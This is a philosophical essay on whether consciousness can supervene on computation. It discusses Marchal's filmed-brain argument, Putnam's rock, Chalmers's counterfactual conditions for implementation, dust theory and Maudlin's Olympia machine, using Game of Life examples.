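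Marchal also gives a shorter argument. On an imaginary planet, people watch films from trains. Each frame stands beside the track with a lamp behind it, and the train's speed makes the picture appear to move. A film of Alice's brain would support her dream even if nobody watched it, so the train can run empty, and then it need not run at all. The lamps are unnecessary too. Alice's dream then depends on a row of motionless pictures, which is not physical activity. Marchal concludes that we should keep mechanism and give up physical supervenience. On his view, consciousness belongs to computations as mathematical objects, and a brain only makes it more probable that a consciousness will be apparent to the rest of us. Someone else could keep physical supervenience and give up mechanism, since the argument is only that the two conflict.

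### One broken gate and all of them

The final step is convincing about films because, as with the flipbook, no part of the picture acts on any other part. Marchal remarks that the movie "lacks causality between its parts" and is only an ordered record of computational states. But the causal connections were lost well before the film was shown, during the exam, when the last of Alice's gates stopped sending signals. If a film of a brain can't support a dream, it is natural to go back and ask whether the particles could support a thought.

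Suppose three gates are in a row, and A triggers B, which triggers C. If a particle triggers B in A's place, interfering with A no longer affects B, but interfering with B still affects C. If a second particle also triggers C in B's place, no gate affects another. Each replacement leaves all the states unchanged but removes one link between the gates, so the fact that the first replacement is harmless doesn't show that the whole series is.

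Marchal's point about prescience is true of each gate, but it doesn't apply to the network. Heath replied that a description of what the whole brain is doing has to include where each gate's input comes from, even if no gate registers the source. He imagined someone throwing a ball at Alice during the exam. She ducks, but only because particles happen to move her muscles at that moment. The ball doesn't affect any of her neurons. On Heath's reading of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, being aware of a ball partly consists in being affected by it, so Lucky Alice, as Heath called her, isn't aware of this one. She isn't strictly a zombie either, because a zombie would pass every scientific test for consciousness, whereas an examination of Alice's gates would immediately show that they weren't responding to one another. Marchal conceded that her performance is fragile, because if a telephone call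 made her move by a millimetre, the particles would miss their targets and she might even die.

Jason Resch, who was unsure whether Alice was conscious, suggested spreading her gates across a field, with no connections between them, and letting cosmic rays trigger each one at the right time. He didn't believe the field would be conscious. Marchal agreed about the field but said it did not concern Alice, because the lucky rays fix her neurons "in a genuine way". This answer depends on what "fix" means. If the rays repaired the gates so that they responded to their neighbours again, Alice would have a working brain and there would be no puzzle. In Marchal's story, the rays merely trigger the gates that should have received a signal. Once all the gates have failed, the wires between them carry nothing, so it is hard to see why the distance between the gates should decide whether Alice is thinking.

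Stathis Papaioannou offered the best defence of Lucky Alice, adapting David Chalmers's "fading qualia" argument. Suppose only the part of her brain that handles vision fails, and random events happen to send the correct signals to the rest. Alice will believe that she sees the exam paper, read it correctly and answer the questions. It seems absurd that she could do all this without any visual experience. And if losing the visual part makes no difference, there seems to be no reason why losing the next part should.

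Heath replied by taking the removals further. Once every neuron in Lucky Alice's head has lost its connections, removing one doesn't affect the others. So we can keep removing them until only the neurons that move her muscles remain, with cosmic rays still driving them. By Papaioannou's reasoning, this "Empty-Headed Alice" must be conscious too. Telmo Menezes had already described an Alice in whom only the output neurons received the lucky signals, and both he and Marchal considered her a zombie. Marchal was happy to accept both lines of reasoning, because together they would give him the contradiction he wanted. But a contradiction only shows that some assumption is wrong, and the assumption that a signal's source never matters is an obvious candidate.

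Papaioannou's argument is strongest when most of the brain still works. The working parts respond to the lucky signals, form beliefs about the exam paper and would respond differently to different signals, so there is somebody who could be mistaken about what she sees. When all the connections have gone, nothing responds to anything, and it is no longer clear that she has any beliefs that could be mistaken. The cases in between still need explaining. Heath admitted that he could make no sense of a half-conscious Alice, and he thought that anyone who denies that Lucky Alice is conscious must say what happens in those cases.

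### Accidents that repeat

Marchal also trusted the lucky particles because, he argued, someone who would step into a teleporter already accepts that a digital description is enough to bring a person back. The restored person couldn't tell whether the description came from Earth or from a random process. Resch replied that simple computations with no causal links between them could not make up a consciousness, though he did not deny that a random process could send a description from which a machine built a conscious being. Russell Standish, who thought that Alice was conscious, compared her to a computer that a tornado assembles by chance in a junkyard. But the parts of that computer, like Swampman's, work together after chance has assembled them.

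Heath found a case that seems to join the two. A teleporter destroys him without making a copy, but cosmic rays happen to strike the receiver so that an exact replica steps out. Heath was sure that this "Lucky Kory" would be conscious, but Lucky Kory would be wrong about his past. If he said he tied his shoes a certain way because of something he learned at ten, the true cause would be cosmic rays. If the accident then happened once a day, then once an hour, then once a second, eventually there would be only a stream of random numbers that happens to look like Heath. If he was conscious after the first accident, at what point did he stop being conscious?

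Suppose a player of the Game of Life follows Conway's rules but replaces every *m*th frame with coin tosses, which by luck always give the frame that the rules require. With *m* = 100, the player works out 99 of every 100 frames from the one before. With *m* = 2, the player works out half of them, and with *m* = 1, none. The frames look identical in every case, but the share that the player works out from the rules falls to zero. Lucky Kory's brain likewise has less and less time to do anything between accidents. The last case therefore differs from the first in more than the number of accidents, although this doesn't show at what point his experience would end, if there is such a point.

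Meeker distrusted the whole method because he thought events this improbable muddle our judgement. He compared them to a game with loaded dice that cosmic rays always happen to knock into a fair sequence, and asked whether that game is fair. The figure of 2^(−*kN*) gives his complaint some force, because nobody has experience of anything like Lucky Alice, and our intuitions about her may be worth little. But Marchal's film needs no luck, so the improbability of the particles can't be the flaw in his argument.

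### States and their causes

Standish (2016), in *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited*, gives a small example of the conflict that Marchal sees. One program combines two stored values with "or", and another combines them with "and". If both values happen to be true, the two programs reach the same state, though they would have reached different states if only one value had been true. *The MGA revisited*, a post on the Everything List, adds that someone could ignore the values and enter the result by hand, or let a film or cosmic rays supply it. The state would again be the same, and the post concludes that consciousness, if it is computation, can't supervene on a physical process.

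Replacing "or" with "and" changes only what would have happened with other stored values, since the two actual values still bring about the result. But when a hand or a cosmic ray supplies the result, the stored values play no part in it. A materialist can therefore deny that Lucky Alice is thinking without appealing to anything that didn't happen, because her gates don't trigger one another, and this is as much a physical matter as the states they are in. Marchal's conflict arises only if "physical activity" means the sequence of states and leaves out what produced them, and materialists have no obvious reason to accept such a narrow definition. Those who also require the right counterfactuals have the harder task of explaining how unused parts could matter to consciousness, a difficulty that Tim Maudlin raised independently in 1989.

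Standish suggests that a multiverse could resolve that difficulty. If quantum mechanics describes many universes, events that don't occur in one occur in another, so the parts that seem unused are physically active somewhere. He thinks this removes the conflict between mechanism and materialism. It does little to support materialism, though, because he also argues that such a multiverse would be rich enough to contain every possible human experience, in which case the underlying hardware would explain nothing about the world people observe.

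He also points out that Marchal's film recorded a real dream and would have been different if Alice had dreamed something else. Her experience is therefore connected to the film through the original run, and projecting the film again does not create a new experience in the projection room. Marchal blocks this reply by asking whether consciousness depends on activity at a particular time and place. The lucky particles in the exam room had no earlier run, so if Alice's thoughts during the exam do not belong to the events in that room, there are no other events they could belong to.

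## A rock whose states can be read as any process

A player who fills a grid by tossing coins decides beforehand that heads means a live cell, so the grid will rarely match the blinker. Matches are easy to find if an observer can instead look at the states first and then decide what each one stands for. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in his 1988 book *Representation and Reality* that this freedom lets us find any process in any ordinary object, such as a rock.

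### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

A rock on a windowsill changes all the time. Its molecules jostle, light falls on it, and the pull of other bodies on it varies. Putnam inferred that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state at two times. The rock's states at four successive minutes, *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ and *p*₄, therefore all differ. If "row" means "*p*₁ or *p*₃" and "column" means "*p*₂ or *p*₄", the rock has gone through row, column, row, column, which is the blinker's trajectory.

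Chalmers (1996) recounts Putnam's example in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* Putnam divided the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven stages and read an object's states during those stages as the states of a machine that alternates between A and B. A longer or less regular sequence only needs more stages. Putnam concluded that every ordinary object open to outside influences *implements*, or really carries out, every *finite-state automaton*, a machine with a finite list of states and a rule for which state follows which. If the right computation is sufficient for consciousness, and a finite-state automaton can perform it, then a rock is conscious. Putnam took this as a reason to reject computational functionalism.

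In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle made a similar claim about the wall behind him. Some pattern of molecular movements in the wall has the same formal structure as Wordstar, an early word processor, so on the standard definition of computation the wall is running Wordstar. If the wall is big enough, it is also running any program that a brain runs. Searle thought a stricter definition that required causal relations between a program's states could probably block this result. More fundamentally, he objected that physical objects have no computational properties of their own. A voltage counts as a 1 or a 0 only because somebody treats it as one, whereas a heart pumps blood whatever anyone thinks of it.

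"Live" groups many different physical states of a board, such as a red counter, a black one, or one slightly off centre, just as "*p*₁ or *p*₃" groups different states of a rock. Chalmers sees no objective line between natural and unnatural groupings that would rule out the rock's, so he doesn't rely on the objection that it is artificial. He looks instead at what the rock would do in other circumstances.

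### The states that do not occur

An automaton's rule specifies what would follow each of its states, even states that never occur. Chalmers therefore requires what he calls strong conditionals: if the system *were* in a physical state that stands for one formal state, it *would* move into a physical state that stands for the next. The rock fails this requirement in two ways.

The transitions that did occur were unreliable. If a cloud had passed over the sun during the first minute, the rock might have gone from *p*₁ to a state with no label, and "column" would not have followed "row". Putnam argued that *p*₁ did determine what came next, given the conditions around the rock throughout the following minute. Chalmers replies that Putnam can't rely on those later conditions. The present state is supposed to lead to the next one, and holding fixed everything that might have disturbed the rock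 doesn't show that it does.

The rock would also have to behave correctly for the other 510 states of the three-by-three grid. To remove the centre cell from the live row, a tester would have to put the rock into a physical state that stands for a row with a gap, but Putnam's labels don't include one. An interpreter could give that label to an unused state, but there is no reason to expect that state to lead to one labelled "empty grid". Chalmers says that Putnam has matched only a *trace* of the automaton, meaning its trajectory in one run. He adds that a videotape of his life could match a trace of him in the same way without being a cognitive system.

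In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, a rejoinder to Chalmers, Bishop (2002) settles for the weaker result that every open system implements the trace of a given automaton over a finite period. That result would still threaten functionalism if unused possibilities could make no difference to experience, which is a separate dispute. But accepting it concedes Chalmers's point about causal structure. Even if the rock shares a trace with the blinker, so does the rule that rotates the picture by a quarter turn, and that rule has a different causal structure.

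### A clock and a dial

Chalmers next shows that his own requirement, as it stands, is too easy to meet. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably moves through a series of different states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Give the dial 512 settings, one for each state of the small grid. When the dial is at setting *s* and the clock has ticked *t* times, let the pair stand for the state that Conway's rules would produce *t* steps after *s*:

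| Dial setting | Clock at 0 | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live row | row | column | row |
| Row with a gap | row with a gap | empty grid | empty grid |
| Block | block | block | block |

Whichever labelled state the object is in, the next tick takes it to a state with the right label. The object therefore satisfies the conditional for all 512 grid states, provided that the clock never runs out of new states. If a tester starts with the gapped row instead of the full row, the next label is "empty grid", as on the board. But the clock ticks the same way at every setting, and whoever drew up the table counted all the neighbours.

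Chalmers attributes the problem to the use of automata that have no input and whose states have no parts. Such an automaton consists only of sequences of states that eventually loop. The row and column form one loop, and the gapped row leads into another, where the empty grid repeats forever. A clock and a dial can reproduce this structure because it is so simple.

When a system takes inputs, the same state can lead to different next states. A clock that ignores its inputs can't imitate that, but an object that records them can. Chalmers compares a machine that always prints zero with one that checks whether a number is prime and then prints zero whatever the answer. If we give the first machine a dial and a record of its inputs, it meets the definition of implementing the second. He points out that, on this definition, any two people who behave alike would also be mentally alike as long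 as each carried a video camera and a dial. He finds this hard to believe, so he looks for a definition that takes a system's parts into account.

### Nine cells in nine places

Each state of what Chalmers calls a *combinatorial state automaton* is a list of separate components. For the small grid, the list is (*S*¹, *S*², …, *S*⁹), with one entry, live or dead, for each cell. There are still 512 states, but each cell must now correspond to its own region of the physical system, and the regions must be able to vary independently.

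Life's rules are local, so we can state the conditionals cell by cell. A corner cell's next state depends on four cells, itself and three neighbours, which have 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations of live and dead. A cell in the middle of an edge depends on six cells, which gives 64 combinations, and the centre cell depends on all nine, which gives 512. The grid therefore has (4 × 16) + (4 × 64) + 512 = 832 conditionals, each about what one region would do if certain regions were in certain states. A machine built to play Life satisfies all of them. If we divide a rock into nine lumps and force the middle one into a different state, we have no reason to expect the other eight to respond as Conway's rules require.

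Putting a clock and a dial in every region doesn't help. If the centre region's dial is set to "live", the region will be in the same physical state one tick later however the other eight dials are set, so it always gets the same label. But whether the centre cell should survive depends on its neighbours, so that label will be wrong for some settings of the other dials.

To get round this, each region would have to copy in the contents of all the others at every step, so that its physical state reflected the whole history of the grid. An interpreter could then label each region's states correctly. But each region's contents would become nine times larger with every step, and about 3.5 billion times larger after ten. Chalmers calculates that in a three-part case, a hundred steps multiply the size by about 5 × 10⁴⁷, and he argues that no realistic system could do this for long. Even if one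 could, he thinks it would not really be carrying out the computation. He suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but leaves the details as an open problem.

### Mallah's independence rules

Mallah, in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, is less willing to leave the problem open, because the same loophole applies to a very small device if it runs for only one step. The example is a weighing scale that seems to test for prime numbers, but the trick works equally well for Life. There are nine weights, one for each cell from top left to bottom right, and each is twice as heavy as the last, so they run from 1 gram to 256. Putting a weight on the scale makes its cell live. Every combination has a different total, so the pointer shows which of the 512 states the grid is in. Each possible reading is labelled with whether the centre cell will be live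 or dead at the next step.

The middle row weighs 8 + 16 + 32 = 56 grams, and the label beside 56 is "live". If a tester removes the centre weight, the pointer falls to 40, where the label is "dead". The weights sit in separate places, the tester can move each one independently, and all 512 conditionals for the centre cell hold. But the scale only adds the weights, and as with the clock and dial, the person who wrote the labels applied Conway's rules.

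Mallah proposes to exclude such cases by limiting how much the physical state behind a label may reveal. There are two basic rules:

- The physical state behind a component's present value must not reveal the earlier values that produced it, except as far as the value itself does.
- The physical state behind one component must not reveal the present values of the others.

The scale breaks the first rule because the label "live" is compatible with 140 earlier states of the grid, but a pointer at 56 is compatible with only one of them. On an ordinary board, a counter in the centre shows only that one of those 140 states came before. The second rule excludes a single dial that an interpreter reads as nine cells, because the position that gives the value of one cell also gives the values of the other eight. A clock and dial together break both rules.

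These rules have to ignore the right details, and Mallah admits that they are sometimes too strict. If there is a single counter on a chessboard, its row and column seem to be independent facts, although both depend on the same 64 squares. Mallah counts them as independent because swapping whole rows never changes the counter's column. A pointer might also carry a slight trace of its past that the labels don't use. In that case, Mallah would group its positions into broad ranges and consider only what the ranges reveal.

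Chalmers had a similar worry about requiring separate regions, since a computer with virtual memory may store the same item in different places at different times. Mallah describes a machine whose parts are scattered in no particular order and joined by a tangle of wires. If each part responds to the right neighbours, the machine can still be a two-dimensional cellular automaton, because the wiring supplies the grid. Each allowance has to be checked in case it readmits trivial systems, so the definition isn't finished. But the rock can be excluded without a finished definition, because it fails even the basic requirement that the transitions be reliable.

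Searle could accept all this and still say that a causal pattern is not a computation until somebody treats it as one. He may be right about the word "computation". But whether we call a counter "live" or "dead" doesn't determine whether removing one part of a machine changes what the other parts do next. A functionalist who thinks that minds depend on causal patterns of this kind can therefore accept Searle's use of the word.

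Chalmers agrees that observers have some freedom, because one object can implement several automata at once, and every object implements the trivial automaton with only one state. If a powerful computer ran two complex AI programs at once, he would expect two minds. Shagrir, however, argues in *computation implementation cognition* that such cases undermine the thesis that the right computation is sufficient for a mind. If he is right, functionalism has a problem even if no rock computes anything.

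### The joke interpretation

A commenter on *The conscious tape* describes a "joke interpretation" that maps the random vibrations of molecules in a rock onto the states of a conscious mind. The puzzle is how this map differs from a more reasonable one that maps a brain's states onto the thoughts they embody. The commenter recommends the discussion in Gary Drescher's *Good and Real*, a book that tries to reconcile a purely mechanical universe with our impressions of our own existence.

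One difference is that the information comes from the map rather than the rock. Suppose the map is a table with the rock's states in the left column and the matching mind states in the right. If we cross out the left column, the right column still contains the whole record, like the pages of a flipbook. We could also replace the rock's states with those of a wall or a bowl of soup without changing the right column. The rock only provides markers that keep the entries in order.

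Someone else in the discussion compared the table to a *one-time pad*, a method of encryption that combines a message with a random key of the same length. If the live row is written as 000111000 and nine measurements of the rock give 101100101, we can compare the two digit by digit, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ, to get 101011101. If we store that number in the table, comparing it with the rock's digits in the same way gives back the row. If we store 111110111 instead, the same rock digits give the column. In this version the table is unreadable without the rock, but the rock's digits were the same whichever picture we wanted, so they contained no information about the blinker.

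The same commenter concluded that the rock isn't conscious, but that the system using the table is conscious while it runs through the sequence. This seems right about the rock, but the claim about the larger system faces the same objection as every other replay, because the system only looks up stored states and never works out one from another.

Manheim (2024), in *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, replaces the rock with a list of whole numbers, where 1 stands for the first step of a computation, 2 for the second, and so on. By Putnam's reasoning, the list would implement the computation. Manheim replies that someone has to carry out the computation elsewhere to match its steps to the numbers, so it is misleading to say that the computation happens in the numbers or in the rock.

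Readers objected that a map does nothing to the object it describes. Popcorn bounces the same way whether or not anyone has mapped it, and a brain can be conscious before anyone maps it, so they saw no reason why the popcorn should need a map first. This is a fair objection to the idea that someone has to make the map. But if a map need only exist in principle, the same popcorn can also be mapped to a different mind, a word processor, or a blinker that breaks Conway's rules halfway through. We therefore learn nothing in particular about the popcorn from the fact that a map exists. Manheim later conceded that "refuting" might be too strong, since it remains hard to say in general what counts as computing.

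One reader suggested measuring how much the object contributes. The measure compares the length of the shortest program that prints a record of someone's brain activity with the length of the shortest program that prints it when given a record of swirling sand. If the second is nearly as long as the first, the sand has contributed almost nothing. This measure should give the rock a low score. But it would give a flipbook of the brain the highest score, because it detects shared content and not shared causal structure, and a program given the flipbook can simply copy the content.

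### Dust theory

One response to Putnam's argument is to accept that every process is present everywhere. This is the dust theory of Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. Yee (1995), in a review of the novel, explains the theory's logic: if only mathematical relationships matter, we can always find some collection of dust particles that fits the pattern we need, and an actual mind no longer differs importantly from a possible one.

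In the novel, Paul Durham tests the idea on a simulated copy of himself. He skips its mental state forward by ten seconds, then computes the missing states in reverse order, and the copy notices nothing. Egan admits in *The Dust Theory*, a set of answers to readers' questions, that nobody could do this, because finding the state at ten seconds means computing thousands of states on the way. He also agrees that the experiment would prove nothing. The copy's final state is fixed in advance, so it would report the same thing whatever the reordering had done to its experience.

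Some readers told Egan that a series of states could be conscious only if each really caused the next. He replies that, according to dust theory, causality is nothing more than correlations between states. But a correlation requires some combinations to be more common than others. If the dust contains every sequence equally often, then each of the 512 possible states follows a row equally often, as with the coins. The row and column seem correlated only after someone has picked out the sequences in which a column follows, which nobody has to do on the board.

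A believer in dust theory might answer that the people inside a sequence can't step outside to see the rest. This answer leads to the theory's main difficulty, which Egan considers strong evidence against the pure version. If every arrangement containing observers exists, those where chaos surrounds the observers should far outnumber those with uniform laws, yet the world we see is extremely orderly. Smith (2000) had made much the same argument in a mailing list post, *Re: Permutation City*.

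Suppose that 20 cells in a grid of 100 make up an observer. Those 20 must follow the rules for the observer to survive, but the other 80 may do anything. For each way the observer continues, the surroundings have 2⁸⁰ possible next states, or about 10²⁴, and only one obeys the rules. A typical surviving observer should therefore see the laws of nature fail at the next step. This is only a toy calculation, and comparing numbers of observers is much harder if there are infinitely many. Egan says that he could never make his dissatisfaction precise.

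Durham tries to single out one history from the dust by starting a cellular automaton in a "Garden of Eden" state, which no earlier state could have produced. He reasons that if he can trace his world back to that state, no other history will fit his experience. The mathematician Yair Glasner pointed out to Egan that a theorem of Moore and Myhill poses a problem for this plan, because an automaton has Garden of Eden states only if some of its states could have arisen in more than one way. On the small grid, for example, the gapped row and the empty grid both lead to the empty grid. Since two of the 512 states share a successor, at least one state must have no predecessor, but anyone who finds the grid empty can't tell which history came before.

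The LessWrong discussion *getting over dust theory* includes the suggestion that lawful simulations might contain a higher density of observers, which would make an orderly world less surprising. This explanation works only if some sequences count for more than others. Mallah says that any computational theory of consciousness needs a way to weight the computations in a system before it can predict what observers should expect to see, and that how to do this is an open question. One could give more weight to sequences in which each state causes the next, but that would bring back the distinction between a process and a mere pattern, which dust theory was supposed to do without.

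## A machine that runs through a recording with unused parts attached

Chalmers's way of excluding the rock makes computing depend partly on states that never occur. But it is hard to see how such states could affect what somebody feels. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, used this difficulty to argue against computational theories of consciousness. He designed a machine that goes through a recorded computation while almost all of its parts stand still. The motionless parts ensure that it would have responded correctly to other inputs. Klein (2019) points out in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"* that the argument doesn't need Putnam's claim that a rock computes everything. Maudlin assumes that a requirement about unused states can exclude the rock, and locates the problem in the requirement itself.

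Maudlin also refuses to rely on the feeling that some materials are too odd to be conscious. For all he knows, pulses of water in pipes could produce a toothache, since how pulses in neurons do so is just as mysterious. He can't find a rational objection even to a conscious machine that takes one step every thousand years and spends the other 999 years in scattered pieces. But the pieces of this machine come together for each step, unlike frames stored on drives in different galaxies.

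### Klara

The argument starts with Klara, an ordinary working computer running a program that, according to computational functionalism, is sufficient for some experience, such as a toothache. Maudlin pictures the computer as clockwork, perhaps as large as the solar system, but any material would do. Klara is a Turing machine, and its program is a *machine table*. For each combination of internal state and symbol read, the table lists what to write, where to move and which state to enter next. The tape is a row of water troughs, where a full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. Klara lowers a float to check whether a trough is full, and can then fill or drain it.

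Nobody knows a program for a toothache, but a program that adds one to a number shows how the machinery works. Let the first three troughs be worth 1, 2 and 4, so that full, full, empty stands for 3. Klara starts at the first trough and follows two instructions:

- If the trough is full, empty it and move to the next.
- If the trough is empty, fill it and stop.

Starting from 3, Klara empties the first trough, empties the second and fills the third, which leaves 4. Each action depends on the water in the troughs. For example, Klara empties the first trough because it is full, and would have filled it if it had been empty.

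A longer program would send Klara back and forth along the tape. Maudlin avoids this by arranging the troughs in the order that one particular run visits them and giving Klara a map of the new layout. If the run returns to a trough, he puts another trough at the later position and joins the two with a pipe, so that they fill and empty together. On this one run, Klara travels in a straight line from left to right.

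### Olympia

A much simpler device can now make the same changes to the tape. An arm carrying a running hose travels along the row. Where Klara emptied a trough, the arm hits a rod that opens the drain. Where she filled one, the hose fills it, and covers keep the water out of the other troughs. Copying the sum 3 + 1 requires rods and covers on the first two troughs and an open top on the third.

The arm doesn't read the tape. The three troughs hold 4 at the end, whatever number they held at the start. If the arm computes anything, it computes a *constant function*, which gives the same output for every input.

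Maudlin makes up for this by adding a float to each trough. A latch holds the float at the height the water had when the recorded run reached that trough. When the arm arrives, it releases the latch, which closes again before the arm can change the water level. If the water is at the recorded height, the float stays where it is. Otherwise, the float rises or falls and pulls a chain.

At the other end of the chain is a complete copy of Klara, stopped by a block of wood between its gears. The copy is already positioned at that trough, in the state that Klara had reached at that step. The chain pulls out the block, the copy starts running, and another chain stops the arm. There is one copy for every step and one more to take over after the last trough, so a run of a million steps needs a million and one Klaras. The arm, the floats and the copies together make up Olympia. (Both names come from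 E. T. A. Hoffmann's story *The Sandman*, whose hero Nathanael falls in love with an automaton called Olympia.)

| Number on the tape | Troughs worth 1, 2, 4 | Arm alone gives | Olympia gives | Copy that starts during the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (recorded run) | full, full, empty | 4 | 4 | none |
| 2 | empty, full, empty | 4 | 3 | first |
| 1 | full, empty, empty | 4 | 2 | second |
| 7 | full, full, full | 4 | 8, using a fourth trough | third |

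Olympia therefore passes an intervention test on its input. For every number *n* from 0 to 7, P(answer = *n* + 1 | do(tape = *n*)) = 1, as it is for Klara.

When a copy is running, Maudlin counts Olympia as being in that copy's state. When only the arm is moving, he counts Olympia as being in the state Klara had at the trough the arm is passing. On these definitions, Olympia follows Klara's machine table whatever is on the tape, and he thinks running a program involves nothing more. He doesn't allow easier definitions, such as one on which a rock on a table changes state at 12:01 just because it is later. Each machine state and each tape mark must be a real physical condition, and neither may be defined in terms of the other.

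### Where the premises conflict

The argument needs four premises:

1. Some program is sufficient for a toothache. Any machine that runs it on the right tape has a toothache while it does so.
2. Nothing has a toothache unless it is carrying out a nontrivial computation.
3. Whether a machine is carrying out a given computation depends partly on what it would do with other tapes.
4. Two systems engaged in exactly the same physical activity over a period have the same experiences, if any, during that period.

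Maudlin says the first, second and fourth claims can't all be true, and treats the third as part of what it means to run a program.

Suppose Olympia runs on the recorded tape of a toothache. By premise 3, Olympia is running the program, so by premise 1 it has a toothache. Then suppose someone unhooks all the copies of Klara and sends the arm along the same tape again. By premise 3, the arm alone computes at most a constant function, so by premise 2 there is no toothache. But both times the arm moved along the row, the water ran in and out, and the copies stood still, perhaps without their gears even touching. Since the same things happened, premise 4 implies that there was a toothache both times or neither time.

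Premises 1 and 2 only tie experience to computation, so the conflict is between premises 3 and 4. Under premise 3, computation depends partly on things that don't happen, but premise 4 allows experience to depend only on things that do. Marchal's argument also relies on a link between experience and physical activity, but he removes parts until none are left instead of adding inactive ones, as Maudlin does.

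A functionalist can hardly give up premise 1, because it is the view in question. Giving up premise 2 would allow a toothache without any interesting computation. Maudlin therefore expects the functionalist to attack premise 4. He defends that premise by pointing out that experiences happen at definite times. Somebody can have a toothache at 12:05, and doctors can produce a pain or a flash of light by stimulating part of the brain at that moment.

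Premise 4 is stronger than the claim that physically identical brains have identical experiences. Olympia with its copies attached is not physically identical to Olympia without them, so a materialist can reject premise 4 and still hold that experience depends on the physical world. They would then have to explain how parts that do nothing contribute to a pain.

### Pins, blocks and rust

One way to keep all four premises is to say that the physical activity does differ, because different things would have happened if the tape had been different. Maudlin answers with the example of a pinball machine, in which a ball released from the same place at the same speed always follows the same path. If we take out some pins that the ball never comes near, it still follows that path, and a physicist would explain its motion in the same way. Removing the pins changes what the ball would have done after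 a harder push, but not how it actually moves.

He then makes the difference between the two Olympias as small as possible. He leaves all the copies connected but hangs a thin strip of metal between the gears of each one, without touching them. If a chain pulled out the wooden block, the gears would jam on the metal. Olympia would no longer give the right answer on other tapes, so by premise 3 it isn't running the program, even though the strip never touches anything during the run.

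The chains might also rust while Olympia runs the same tape repeatedly. Eventually they become so weak that they would snap if a float pulled them. Nothing pulls them, so the arm moves as it always did, but on the computational view the toothache has stopped.

These examples are persuasive because the small changes are so far from anything that actually happens. The same reasoning applies to the flipbook. Suppose someone hides a small computer behind each page that starts only if a reader alters that page. If the reader erases the centre cell of the blinker's row, the computer on page one works out the next state and page two shows an empty grid. The book now passes the erased-cell test. But if nobody erases anything, the computers stay off and the reader sees the same printed pages. It is hard to believe that adding the computers has turned flicking through the book into a run of the Game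 of Life. So the fact that a system would respond correctly to every change doesn't guarantee that one state is bringing about the next.

Maudlin applies the point to brains as well. Suppose researchers record every neuron in a person's brain on two occasions and find exactly the same pattern of firing. They would surely infer that the person had the same experience both times. But if a connection that played no part in the activity broke between the two recordings, the brain would now respond differently in some situation that never arose. If consciousness requires the right responses to every possible input, the person might have been conscious on the first occasion and not on the second, which Maudlin finds incredible.

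He considers whether the functionalist could give up computational theories of consciousness but keep those of intelligence or understanding, since intelligence and understanding have more to do with what someone could do. He thinks the same difficulty would arise. Olympia would solve a problem intelligently with the metal strips out of the way, but with the strips in place it would produce the same solution in the same way stupidly. This seems less damaging than the toothache, because we often ask other questions to find out whether somebody understood an answer. But we ask those questions to find out how the person reached the first answer, and Olympia reached it by following the rods in both cases.

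Maudlin's conclusion is compatible with some kinds of functionalism. A brain with silicon neurons, or one made of water tanks that send pulses to one another, might be conscious, because its parts still act on each other. Olympia keeps the connections "if this had been different, that would have been different" but removes the physical processes that normally support them. Maudlin compares the result to a film. Each motionless copy of Klara preserves one moment of a computation, and as the arm passes along the row, the copies give the impression of Klara at work, much as still frames in a projector give the impression of movement.

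He contrasts Olympia with "The Story of a Brain" by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff, in which someone cuts the connections between a brain's neurons, attaches a device to each neuron to trigger it at the right time, and then scatters the neurons across the universe, like the gates in Resch's field. A functionalist can say that this brain has stopped running its program, because neuron B would now fire even if neuron A didn't. Olympia is harder to dismiss because it still has the right dependence.

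### Deleting a robot's unused instructions

Bishop, who answered Chalmers about the rock, has a companion argument that removes parts instead of adding them. Suppose a robot's program makes it conscious, and we know what input it will receive over the next few minutes. At each step the program has a transition for every input that might arrive, but the robot will use only one of them. We delete the others one at a time. The robot still moves and speaks exactly as before, because none of the deleted transitions would have occurred. Eventually only the sequence of states for this one input is left.

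If the robot's experience stopped or gradually faded, then deleting an instruction that the robot never used would have changed what it felt. If the experience never stopped, then going through the right series of states is enough for experience. Bishop thinks that any open physical system goes through such a series under some interpretation, so experience would then be everywhere. He concludes that we must either give up computational theories of the mind or accept *panpsychism*, the view that the basic elements of the physical world are all conscious.

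We can carry out the deletions in two ways, with different results. Suppose that each of Klara's troughs has its own tap and drain. In calculating 3 + 1, Klara never uses the taps on the first two troughs or the drain on the third. We can remove all three and Klara will still lower its float, detect that the first trough is full, and empty it for that reason. If the starting number had been 2, Klara would have failed to fill the first trough, but on this run every action is still a response to the water.

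We could also take out the float, leaving only the instructions "empty, empty, fill". Klara would then do what the arm does. This second kind of deletion removes something that was active during the run, because the float touched the water and the gears responded to it. So someone who thinks the experience stops here doesn't have to say that an unused part made the difference.

Bishop's argument is therefore strongest against people who think experience requires the whole program, including its unused branches. It doesn't show that experience would continue if the robot stopped using its input altogether.

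### When the input does the work

Barnes (1991), in *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, argues that Olympia isn't computing, because in a genuine computation the input must be an active cause of what the machine does. Klara meets this condition, since the water in the first trough lifts the float, which leads Klara to open the drain. At the same trough, Olympia's arm opens the drain because of a rod that somebody put there after studying an earlier run.

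Each machine's ability to respond to other numbers can now be separated from what happens when the number is 3:

| Machine, with 3 on the tape | Does the water lead the machine to fill or drain the trough? | Would the machine respond correctly to other numbers? |
|---|---|---|
| Klara | yes | yes |
| Klara without the unused taps and drain | yes | no |
| Olympia | no | yes |
| The arm alone | no | no |

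If Barnes is right, neither Olympia nor the arm alone runs the program, so a functionalist can say that neither has a toothache. This is consistent with premise 4, because the two systems have the same activity and get the same verdict.

The water arguably plays some part in Olympia's run. When the arm unlatches the first float, only the water keeps the float from falling and starting a copy of Klara, which would stop the arm. So the arm carries on partly because of the water. On Lewis's account this counts as causation, since the arm would have stopped without the water, but on Salmon's approach it seems not to. Either way, the water affects only whether the arm keeps going, not whether it fills or drains the trough, which is what a machine has to determine when it adds one.

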